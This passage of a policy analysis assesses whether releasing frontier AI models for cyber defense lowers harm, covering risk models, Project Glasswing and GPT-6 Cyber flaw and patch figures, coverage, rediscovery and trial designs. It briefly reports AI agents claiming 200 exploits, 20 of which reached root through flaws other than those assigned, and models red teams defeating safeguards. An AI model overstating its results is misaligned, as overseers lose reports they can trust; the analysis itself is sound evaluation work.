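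Clymer and colleagues include safeguards in this kind of estimate. Their example concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who use an AI assistant to attempt some large-scale harm. Risk is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage from a success and the average chance of success, which depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. To measure how much time the safeguards add, the developer pays a red team to get past them. Suppose a novice would need 20 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30. The novice would then need 50 days, so anyone who gives up after 40 would not reach that chance.

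The risk model's output is "uplift", the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The developer deploys the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold, without weighing benefits. In the model, uplift can also change after release. In one illustrative simulation, someone discovers a technique that defeats all the safeguards at once, and risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time.

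Clymer and colleagues leave hardening out of their example but explain how to add it, by lowering either the damage from a successful attempt or the chance of success. They also refer to arguments that open-weight models will "offset their danger by improving societal resilience". This is a risk-reduction claim, even though "offset" suggests compensation.

Uplift is the difference between harm with the release and harm without it, so the effect of hardening depends on whether the fixes would exist without the release. Suppose that fixes cut damage by 30 percent in the worked example. If they would exist either way, harm is 980 with the release and 700 without it, and the uplift is 280. If they exist only because of the release, harm is 980 with it and 1,000 without it, and the uplift is −20. The analyst has to decide which is true before entering the fixes, since lowering the damage figure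 both with and without the release can never show that a harmful model reduced total harm.

Attackers may also get help from somewhere else if the developer withholds the model. Commey models this by giving each group a rate at which it obtains an adequate substitute, for instance by stealing a model or using a foreign one. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and have a 61 percent chance of obtaining a substitute within a year. Defenders wait about 1.43 years on average and have a 50 percent chance. The longer the period under study, the less the release adds to what sophisticated attackers could do anyway. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find substitutes, gain almost the full capability from a public release. A single value of u averages over both kinds of attacker and can hide this difference.

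### Estimating the value of a head start

Each round of Landolt and colleagues' game represents a week in which the attacker and the defender each attempt one step, such as finding a flaw or testing a patch. A more capable AI model makes success more likely. They mainly study the move from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to Claude Mythos Preview. The inputs came from a panel of language models, which estimated that the weekly chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit rose from 14 percent with Opus 4.6 to 26 percent with Mythos Preview, while the chance of creating a patch rose less, from 24 to 31 percent.

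If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw gives these times:

| Who has which model | Weeks until attackers have an exploit | Weeks until defenders ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defenders have Mythos Preview, attackers have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

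The newer model speeds up both sides, but when both have it, the attackers' lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. Defenders finish first only when they alone have the newer model. These averages leave out the attackers' option of working backward from a patch, which the full game includes.

Landolt and colleagues then solved the game for two flaws and found that the best policy was to give defenders the model 24 weeks before everyone else. Compared with immediate public release, this lowered attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. The result was fairly robust when they varied the panel's estimates 150 times in a version with one flaw. Some head start was best in 95 percent of cases, though the median length was only 12 weeks.

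A second comparison estimated what would happen if attackers and defenders always had the same model, from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's overall result barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. In the formula, better defense roughly canceled the rise in u.

The game favors defenders in other ways. They can see how far the attacker has got, and every system has the patch nine weeks after its release, a figure the researchers took from an industry average. The patch also stops the exploit completely wherever it is installed, so the game has no permanently unprotected group like the one whose losses rise from 500 to 700 in the worked example. How much this matters depends on real patching rates. But the game's attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores the cost of attacking, which overstates the harm.

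Attackers in the game also remain a generation behind until the head start ends. Commey drops this assumption and calculates the chance that defenders will put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

μ / (μ + λ) × [1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)]

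At the paper's baseline rates of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers quick (λ = 4), the chance falls to 11 percent, and extending the head start indefinitely would barely improve it. Announcing a long period of defender-only access therefore does not show that it will protect anyone. Commey chose the rates for illustration and notes that nobody has measured how long either group needs.

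### Adding benefits to the calculation

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the developer's payoff is the defender's result minus a penalty for each week of delay. The penalty represents everything the developer gives up by keeping the model from the public. In the Mythos Preview case it is 0.05 a week, where 1 is the damage from exploiting a fully unpatched flaw for one week. The penalty for a 24-week head start is therefore 1.2, while the defender's result improves by 3.48. The researchers had no public data for estimating the penalty, so they tried a range of values. Higher values led to shorter head starts.

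A developer who chose a shorter head start for this reason would be making an offset claim, because avoiding losses from delay does not reduce attacks. Landolt and colleagues add that the developer weighs its own losses from delay, so it may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. In the game, the recommended number of weeks depends on how much the developer values an early release, as well as on the needs of defense.

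Commey separates harm from benefits more fully. The welfare of a policy is its benefits minus its harm, with future years counting for less, and minus a one-time loss for consequences that nobody can reverse, such as the permanent spread of model weights. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Defense appears only within harm, where it narrows the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. This makes it possible to see which claim supports a policy. The paper's formulas and baseline inputs give the following breakdown for three of the four policies, in units that have no monetary meaning:

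| Policy | Harm from sophisticated attackers | Harm from opportunistic misuse | Irreversible loss | Other benefits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.23 | −1.46 |
| Open weights with safeguards | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.97 | −1.11 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 1.14 | −1.96 |

Open weights with safeguards have higher welfare than controlled access, but they also cause more total harm. They give many more defenders a usable model, which lowers harm from sophisticated attackers by 0.59. However, harm from opportunistic misuse rises by 0.60, and the irreversible loss adds another 0.38. The risk-reduction claim is therefore false for these inputs. Welfare is higher because the other benefits of open release are 0.74 larger. Quoting only the welfare figures could easily give the impression that open weights had made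 people safer.

The fourth policy, a defender-first period followed by open weights with safeguards, had the highest welfare at the baseline (−1.07). The best length for the defender-first period was 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first period in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the input ranges the analyst chooses, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones.

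The assumed benefits had a large effect on these results. Controlled access was best in 31.5 percent of combinations when the additional benefits of wider release were in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 6.5 percent when they were in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. An analyst can test how much a conclusion depends on the offset claim by giving every policy the same benefits and rerunning the comparison. With equal benefits, controlled access beats both kinds of immediate open-weight release at Commey's baseline.

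## What evidence shows that defense has lowered the harm

Developers who say that a model helps defenders usually support the claim with a count of the software flaws it has found. But finding a flaw doesn't prevent an attack by itself. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the software's maintainers, write a fix and install it on the exposed systems. The harm from a release falls only if the fix then stops an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, and some flaws fail to get through each of the earlier steps.

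### The chain from flaw to prevented attack

| Step | Why cases drop out | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | The model misses the flaws that attackers use | Candidate flaws, by severity |
| Confirmed | Nobody can reproduce the problem, or it turns out to be harmless | Share of checked candidates that are real |
| Reported | Reviewers have a backlog, or someone else has already reported the flaw | Reports sent, without duplicates |
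| Fixed | Maintainers lack time, reject the report or write an incomplete fix | Share of reported flaws with a working fix, and the time it took |
| Fix installed | Owners put off updates, or a device no longer receives them | Coverage, weighted by expected damage |
| Attack prevented | Attackers never knew about the flaw, or they get in another way | Successful attacks, compared with an estimate of how many would have happened without the fix |

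AI tools have made it much easier to confirm suspected flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that early experiments with AI produced too many false alarms to be practical. Newer tools write and run a test case for each suspected flaw and discard any flaw they cannot reproduce. The steps after confirmation still depend mostly on people.

### Project Glasswing

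Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use it. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and more than 99 percent of its findings reportedly had no patch yet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, gives detailed figures from the company's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

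| Open-source scan at May 22 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

About 91 percent of the checked candidate flaws were real, but maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said this was because most reports were still within the customary 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also said a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Since 455 were still open, that average presumably covers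 only the flaws maintainers fixed quickly, and it will rise as they finish the slower ones.

Later figures make the 90-day deadline a weaker explanation. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the company's total of 1,596 reports across 281 projects as of May 22. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 percent. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 61 percent of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some will never need one, because by May Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them, at the maintainers' request.

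The patch count does not show that Glasswing caused the patches, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched if a patch landed after the report was sent. That would include a patch the maintainer was already writing.

Critics have used much lower figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6 percent of the 37,966 total findings. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity compared this to a staggering failure. But most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so the percentage reflects delays in checking and reporting as well as in fixing. The ledger also lists only 7,349 of the findings, and Anthropic's own total of 629 patches is almost three times Garrity's count. Anyone quoting a fix rate for Glasswing therefore needs to state which counts of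 fixes and findings it uses.

Checking is also still slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000. It now offers maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives a true positive rate of 94.2 percent. Both figures could be correct, because curl is a single project and reports that people have already checked should be more reliable than raw ones. Maintainers who receive raw reports have to check them, which leaves less time for writing fixes.

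In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to the May figures because outsiders could not verify them. He complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing details of an unpatched flaw would put users at risk, so in the meantime it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Once the details are public, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint and that Anthropic had them earlier. The fingerprint does not show how serious the flaw is or whether anyone has fixed it.

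Organizations have fixed flaws faster when they found them in their own code. Mozilla fixed its 271 Firefox flaws within a single version of the browser. Anthropic also reports that corporate customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a product that scans their own code. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so those patches belong in the baseline for any decision to release a stronger model.

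### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model trained for security research, and at first limited it to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mozilla had released fixes for many of them. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* says Mozilla had fixed over 60, and ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* implies that it had fixed all 81. By any of these accounts, Mozilla did well at fixing the flaws.

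OpenAI's researchers also searched the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and many other devices. They looked for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account gain root access, which is full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the search, which took place in mid-October.

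| Linux kernel run | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 |
| Distinct flaws with a working exploit for root access | 948 |
| Of those, previously unknown | 588 |
| Critical findings reported with proposed patches | 304 |
| Flaws with a root exploit patched in the main version of Linux after ten days | 61 |

The figure of 588 comes from Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, and the figure of 304 from PCQuest. In an early run, the AI agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agents had reached root access through a different flaw from the one assigned.

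Linux would probably have received the 61 patches without GPT-6 Cyber. When the ten days ended, people outside OpenAI were already publicly reporting and discussing another 299 of the flaws. The 61 patched flaws, these 299 and the 588 previously unknown flaws add up to exactly 948, which suggests that OpenAI counted a flaw as unknown only if nobody had patched it or discussed it publicly. If so, other people had found all 61 of the patched flaws.

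The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* combines several steps between finding a flaw and protecting users. OpenAI's system wrote a proposed patch for each of the 948 flaws, but a proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it, and the article reports that they had accepted 61. OpenAI had sent most of its reports only recently, so it is too early to tell how many of the 304 proposed patches will reach users.

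### What is known about installation

Neither company's headline figures include coverage. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said that GPT-6 Cyber "helped us ship fixes to millions of users". Shipping a fix makes it available, but users still have to receive and install it. Coverage is probably high for Firefox, because the browser updates itself by default. A Linux fix has to go through more steps. After the kernel's maintainers accept it, the companies that package Linux or build it into devices have to adopt it, and then each machine's owner has to update.

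Anthropic acknowledges that patches often take a long time to be widely installed. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that operators of critical infrastructure find it especially hard to patch. She says that how much the project will help organizations with fewer resources is an open question. Landolt and colleagues allow nine weeks for a patch to reach every system, which would be optimistic for such organizations.

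Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. A browser maker can count how many users run each version, and researchers can scan the internet for servers that still run old software. Machines inside a hospital's private network are harder to count, and a break-in there may do the most damage.

### Why a fixed flaw may prevent no attack

Security researchers debated the value of finding flaws long before AI could find them. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla compared what happens when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and the maker publishes a fix with what happens when nobody publishes anything. The fix also shows attackers where to look, and many users will not install it in time. Without publication, the flaw does damage only if attackers find it themselves. If they were unlikely to find it, publishing the fix may do more harm than good. Rescorla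 looked for evidence that years of searching had reduced the number of flaws left to find, and found no clear improvement.

The argument depends on how often two parties find the same flaw, and two studies published in 2017 estimated this differently. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other software and estimated that researchers independently rediscover 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. The estimates may differ because people who collect exploits want flaws that others will not find, while researchers who report flaws to the same software makers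 often search the same places.

A simplified calculation shows why the rate matters. Let p be the chance that attackers will find a flaw within a year if nobody publishes a fix, and let c be coverage. If publishing the fix reveals the flaw to every attacker, the share of systems exposed to attack is 1 − c. Without publication, all systems are exposed, but only with probability p. If attackers exploit every flaw they know, publishing the fix lowers expected damage only when:

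1 − c < p

Coverage would have to exceed 94 percent at the RAND rate of about 6 percent, and 80 percent at a rate of 20 percent. These thresholds are rough, because attackers ignore many published flaws, and an attack through a secret flaw can be worse because nobody is watching for it. But they show that fixing a flaw is more valuable when attackers were likely to find it anyway. Stronger AI models in the hands of attackers raise that likelihood, p, which makes a given fix more worthwhile but also makes the world more dangerous.

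Fixes can reveal the flaws they repair. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes a case from May 2026. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag to the kernel's security team, which agreed to keep it secret until May 12 while patches were being prepared. On May 7, a developer who didn't know about the agreement spotted the flaw in a public code change and published it. Kim then disclosed the flaw before the patches were ready. The developer said no AI was involved, but AI models can also read code changes, and much faster than people can.

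#### Rediscovery in 2026

Independent discovery seems to have become more common, although the available figures mostly count defenders finding the same flaws as other defenders. In OpenAI's Linux run, other people apparently already knew of 360 of the 948 exploitable flaws, or 38 percent. In Anthropic's ledger, VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November, about 23 percent of the public entries. Some of these may be Anthropic's own repeated findings. VulnCheck had earlier noticed several flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them, and an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before. These percentages are not yearly rates, so they can't be compared directly with those of 2017.

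Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation was tempted to assume that if a researcher found a flaw with a language model, others can easily find it too, which would make secrecy pointless. The developer Greg Dahlman replied that agreements to keep Linux flaws secret last two weeks at most, which is too short for details given to one model to be used in training another. His reply addresses leaks through training data, but two people could also find the same flaw by asking the same model to search the same code.

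Fixing a flaw prevents more harm if attackers would soon have found it, but the release deserves less credit if other defenders would soon have fixed it anyway. A developer who claims that a release reduced risk therefore needs to estimate rediscovery by attackers and by other defenders separately. Evidence that others were finding the same flaws helps only if it shows which group they belonged to.

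#### Other ways in

Attackers need only one flaw that works. In an invented example, a system has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of knowing each one, independently of the others. If n flaws remain, the chance that the attacker knows at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Flaws fixed | Flaws remaining | Chance that the attacker can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
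| 500 | 500 | 99% |
| 900 | 100 | 63% |
| 990 | 10 | 10% |

In the example, most of the benefit comes from fixing the last hundred flaws, while fixing the first half achieves almost nothing. In practice, the benefit would be spread more evenly if defenders fixed the easiest flaws first, because attackers are most likely to know those. OpenAI's conclusion from the Linux run fits the example. Its researchers warned that a well-resourced attacker with a basic account on an out-of-date operating system should be assumed to have the equivalent of root access. A few dozen more patches on such a machine will not keep that attacker out.

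Whether defenders can ever reach the last hundred flaws depends on how many there are in total. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered Rescorla's doubts with data from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the oldest code as time passed over a period of seven and a half years. The decline was slow, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. Twenty years later, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw was probably in the code for most of the study period, but the study's data could include only reported flaws. Its long life also suggests that attackers may never have found it, although a careful attacker would have kept it secret.

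The evidence from Firefox is similarly hard to interpret. Months after Mozilla fixed the flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 serious flaws in the browser. But a stronger model finds flaws that a weaker one misses, so the new discoveries do not show that the earlier fixes were useless against attackers with weaker models.

### What the record of attacks shows so far

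Data on actual attacks is sparse and ambiguous. According to October figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group, cited by ITPro, the monthly number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and the number that attackers exploited had risen similarly. These increases would be surprising if AI had already made software safer overall, though they might have been larger without defensive AI.

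VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. Successful defense could also explain the low number, if defenders installed fixes before attackers could act. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to compare these flaws with others of similar severity in similar software, and check how quickly users installed each fix.

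In the one prevented crime that Anthropic reports, Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account. The model helped to spot an attack in progress rather than fix a flaw. One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether the bank's older controls would have caught the transfer anyway.

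### Studies that would test the claim

The most direct test would be to stagger access by lottery. Developers already admit defenders in waves. Anthropic started with about 50 partners and added about 150 organizations in June, and OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-6 Cyber over several weeks. If more organizations qualify than a wave can hold, the developer could choose the first group at random, then compare the number of successful attacks on each group until the second group gets access. The lottery would make it unlikely that the first group did better only because it had better security teams.

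Such a study would need many participants. If 10 percent of organizations normally suffer a serious break-in each year, and access halves that rate, researchers would need about 430 organizations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the normal rate is 1 percent, they would need about 4,700 in each group. Project Glasswing is too small for either study. Several developers could pool their programs, or researchers could count more frequent events, such as attackers first getting into a network.

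Spillovers between organizations can also distort the comparison. If an organization with access to the model contributes a fix to shared software, the fix also protects organizations still waiting for access, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Attackers who move from protected organizations to unprotected ones would make it look more useful than it is. Researchers could detect this movement by also tracking organizations in neither group.

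When researchers can't assign a fix by lottery, they can compare systems that have it with similar systems that don't. But organizations that install updates promptly are usually careful in other ways too. To check for this, researchers can look at attacks that the fix could not affect. If organizations with a patched browser also lose less money to fraudulent phone calls, part of the difference comes from better management. Researchers can also set up decoy computers, identical except for the fix, and watch what attackers do to them. Decoys quickly show how many attacks a fix stops, but not how much damage real organizations avoid.

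Laboratory studies could show whether hardening a program exhausts its supply of flaws. A team could run the same model, with the same budget, on versions of the program from before and after a round of fixes. If the model found far fewer flaws in the later version, the fixes would have made that kind of search harder. Comparing GPT-6 Cyber's results with those of its predecessors cannot show this. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, exploited 166 Linux flaws in the same testing system where GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, but the increase mainly reflects a better model.

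Two independent searches can also give an estimate of the total supply. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one search finds a flaws, another finds b, and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / m

For instance, if one team finds 400 flaws and another finds 300, with 60 in common, the estimated total is 2,000. Together they have found 640, so about two-thirds remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and both teams will tend to find the easy ones. If the second team used the kind of model that attackers have, the overlap would also be a rough measure of how many of the first team's findings attackers would rediscover, in this case 15 percent.

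### Judging before the outcomes are in

A developer may object that this standard is impossible to meet. Release decisions take weeks, reliable data on attacks takes a year or more, and by then newer models will have replaced the one under study. Waiting also leaves open flaws that defenders could have used the model to close. The objection is reasonable, and it would be wrong to dismiss a risk-reduction claim merely because nobody has yet counted the prevented attacks.

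Earlier steps of the chain can provide evidence within weeks, but evidence from the steps nearest the end is the most valuable. One good early indicator is the share of exposed systems that have a fix installed 30 days after its release. Another is the share of fixes that users install before the first known attack through the flaw. The number of candidate flaws is a poor indicator because it can grow while protection stays the same. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's findings rose by almost 12,000 between September and November, while the number of fixes in the ledger rose by 15. A large volume of reports can even delay fixes for more urgent flaws.

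Another useful indicator is whether maintainers are reducing their backlog of reported flaws. According to ITPro, Linux creator Linus Torvalds wrote on November 8 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". OpenAI supports this work in open-source projects through its Patch the Planet program, and reported that the security company Trail of Bits had identified hundreds of issues in 19 projects and merged dozens of patches. Anthropic has also said that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and deploying patches.

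Early indicators can disprove a claim sooner than they can prove it. In the earlier worked example, a general release needs about 48 percent coverage to break even. If coverage is 20 percent near the end of the period named in the claim, the strong claim has failed under the example's assumptions, and there is no need to wait for a count of break-ins. Coverage of 60 percent would be encouraging, but the claim could still be false if attackers had found other ways in.

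A developer could make its claim about defense testable by naming, before a release, the indicators it will track and the values that would lead it to narrow access again. This works best when users reach the model through the developer's own servers, because once the weights are public, the developer can no longer reverse its decision if coverage figures are disappointing.

### Why biology is different

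Defending against a disease takes more steps than patching software. Someone has to identify the threat, design a vaccine or drug, test it in people, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it to each patient. A software company can copy a patch a million times at almost no cost and withdraw it if it causes trouble, but each dose of a vaccine has to be made and transported, and it can't be taken back once injected.

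Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took much less time than testing, producing and delivering it. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines in December, after exceptionally fast trials. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An AI model that designs vaccines faster would have saved a few days out of nearly two years, unless it also sped up trials, production or delivery. A developer who argues that a biology model will help defenders as quickly as it could help an attacker has to explain how it would shorten these slower steps.

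Some biological defenses, such as ventilation, air filters and stocks of protective masks, work against many airborne diseases, so governments can install or buy them before they know which pathogen they will face. These defenses are more like a general improvement in computer security than a patch. Vaccination can also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of an infection, whereas an attacker blocked by a patch may move on to another computer.

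The result is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. Break-ins are common enough to compare across groups of organizations, but deliberate biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be almost no evidence that defenses had improved. Evidence for a risk-reduction claim in biology therefore has to come almost entirely from the earlier steps, such as how quickly a country can detect an outbreak and how many doses it can deliver in the following month.

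## What evidence shows that benefits justify the harm

A release that leaves attackers stronger than before can still be worth making if it does enough good. In the earlier worked example, a general release caused $160 million more harm a year than defender-only access but brought $300 million in other benefits. Both figures were assumptions. A developer who relies on such a comparison has to show where the $300 million comes from and why people who may receive none of it should bear the added harm.

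### What an offset claim must establish

An offset claim has six requirements, and most of them combine a question of fact with a value judgment.

| Requirement | What evidence can settle | What remains a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit is large enough | How many people use the model, and what changes for them | What those changes are worth compared with, say, a cancelled operation |
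| This release causes it | What the same people would have done without the release | Little, once the analyst has chosen the baseline |
| Narrower access would not deliver it | How much of the benefit vetted users could produce | How much extra benefit justifies a wider risk |
| The distribution is acceptable | Who gains and who bears the harm | Whether gains to one group can justify losses to another |
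| The worst cases are acceptable | How likely they are, and how much damage they would do | Whether they deserve more weight than their probability gives them |
| The decision-maker may accept the harm for others | What those people want, and what the law allows | Whether the developer has the right to decide for them |

Better defense can reduce the harm that benefits must outweigh. If faster patching cut the added harm from 160 to 40, a benefit of 50 would exceed it. But someone would still have to make a value judgment about whether gains to programmers can justify losses to hospitals.

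To show that a release causes a benefit, a developer has to measure benefits and harms against the same baseline. Suppose a developer argues that the release adds little harm because attackers could get the same help from a rival's model. Customers could probably get much of the benefit from the rival too, so B shrinks along with H₂ − H₀. The developer can avoid this conclusion only by showing that customers have fewer alternatives than attackers do.

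Benefits can justify the additional harm from wider access only if narrower access would not bring them. If publishing a model's weights would bring 300 units of benefit, and hosted access would bring 250 of those, only the remaining 50 can justify the additional harm from publishing the weights.

### Why activity overstates benefit

AI developers often describe benefits in terms of activity, such as code written or hours saved. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra activity from AI coding tools turns into finished software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because people who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been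 using it privately.

The study covered autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A "release" in this study is a packaged version of a program, not an AI model made available to others.

| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
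| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows the effect. If x is the supply of code, h is human effort and both have equal weight, output is:

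Y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from x = h = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 percent unless people also did more of the other work.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally increased since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. MIT Sloan summarized this as a finding that adopting AI tools did not lead to more downloads. That slightly overstates the result, because the figures are trends for all new apps and do not compare developers who adopted AI with those who did not.

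The study shows how much an offset claim can depend on the choice of measure. If a developer had arrived at the benefit of 300 by valuing a 180 percent increase in activity, but the real benefit grew only in line with releases, B would be 50. The offset claim would then fail, because the added harm is 160. The study does not show that AI coding tools bring little benefit, since it leaves out software that companies write for their own use and measures quality only indirectly.

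Autocomplete and interactive agents had already raised commits by about 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180 percent. Someone deciding whether to release an autonomous agent should count only the added gain, about 17 percent more commits than developers were making with the older tools.

Revenue is another convenient measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used it to calculate how much benefit would outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators based this ratio on aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue. For example, if an industry earned $500 billion and caused 500 deaths a year, the ratio would be $1 billion per death, and a shipping business that earned $10 billion a year could justify up to 10 deaths a year. Koessler and colleagues doubt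 that this method would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

### How medicine regulators weigh benefits and risks

Medicine regulators make offset decisions routinely, since almost every effective drug harms some patients. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration organizes its assessment of a new drug around four topics:

1. How serious the condition is
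2. What treatments patients already have
3. What benefits the drug has shown
4. What its risks are, and how doctors and manufacturers can manage them

Under each topic, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions and reasons, so a reader can tell the facts from the judgment. They do not have to convert everything into a single number.

For example, the agency approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. In the main trial, patients who took the drug had about two-thirds fewer relapses than patients who took a placebo. Three months after approval, the manufacturers suspended sales because some patients had developed a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Investigators later estimated the risk of infection at about 1 in 1,000 over 18 months of treatment. In June 2006, the agency let the drug return under a program that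 required doctors, clinics and patients to enroll, and patients to acknowledge the risk.

This decision met most of the requirements of an offset claim. The randomized trial measured the benefit and showed that the drug caused it. The enrollment program limited access and let doctors watch for new infections. The patients who bore the risk were the ones who stood to gain, and each could refuse.

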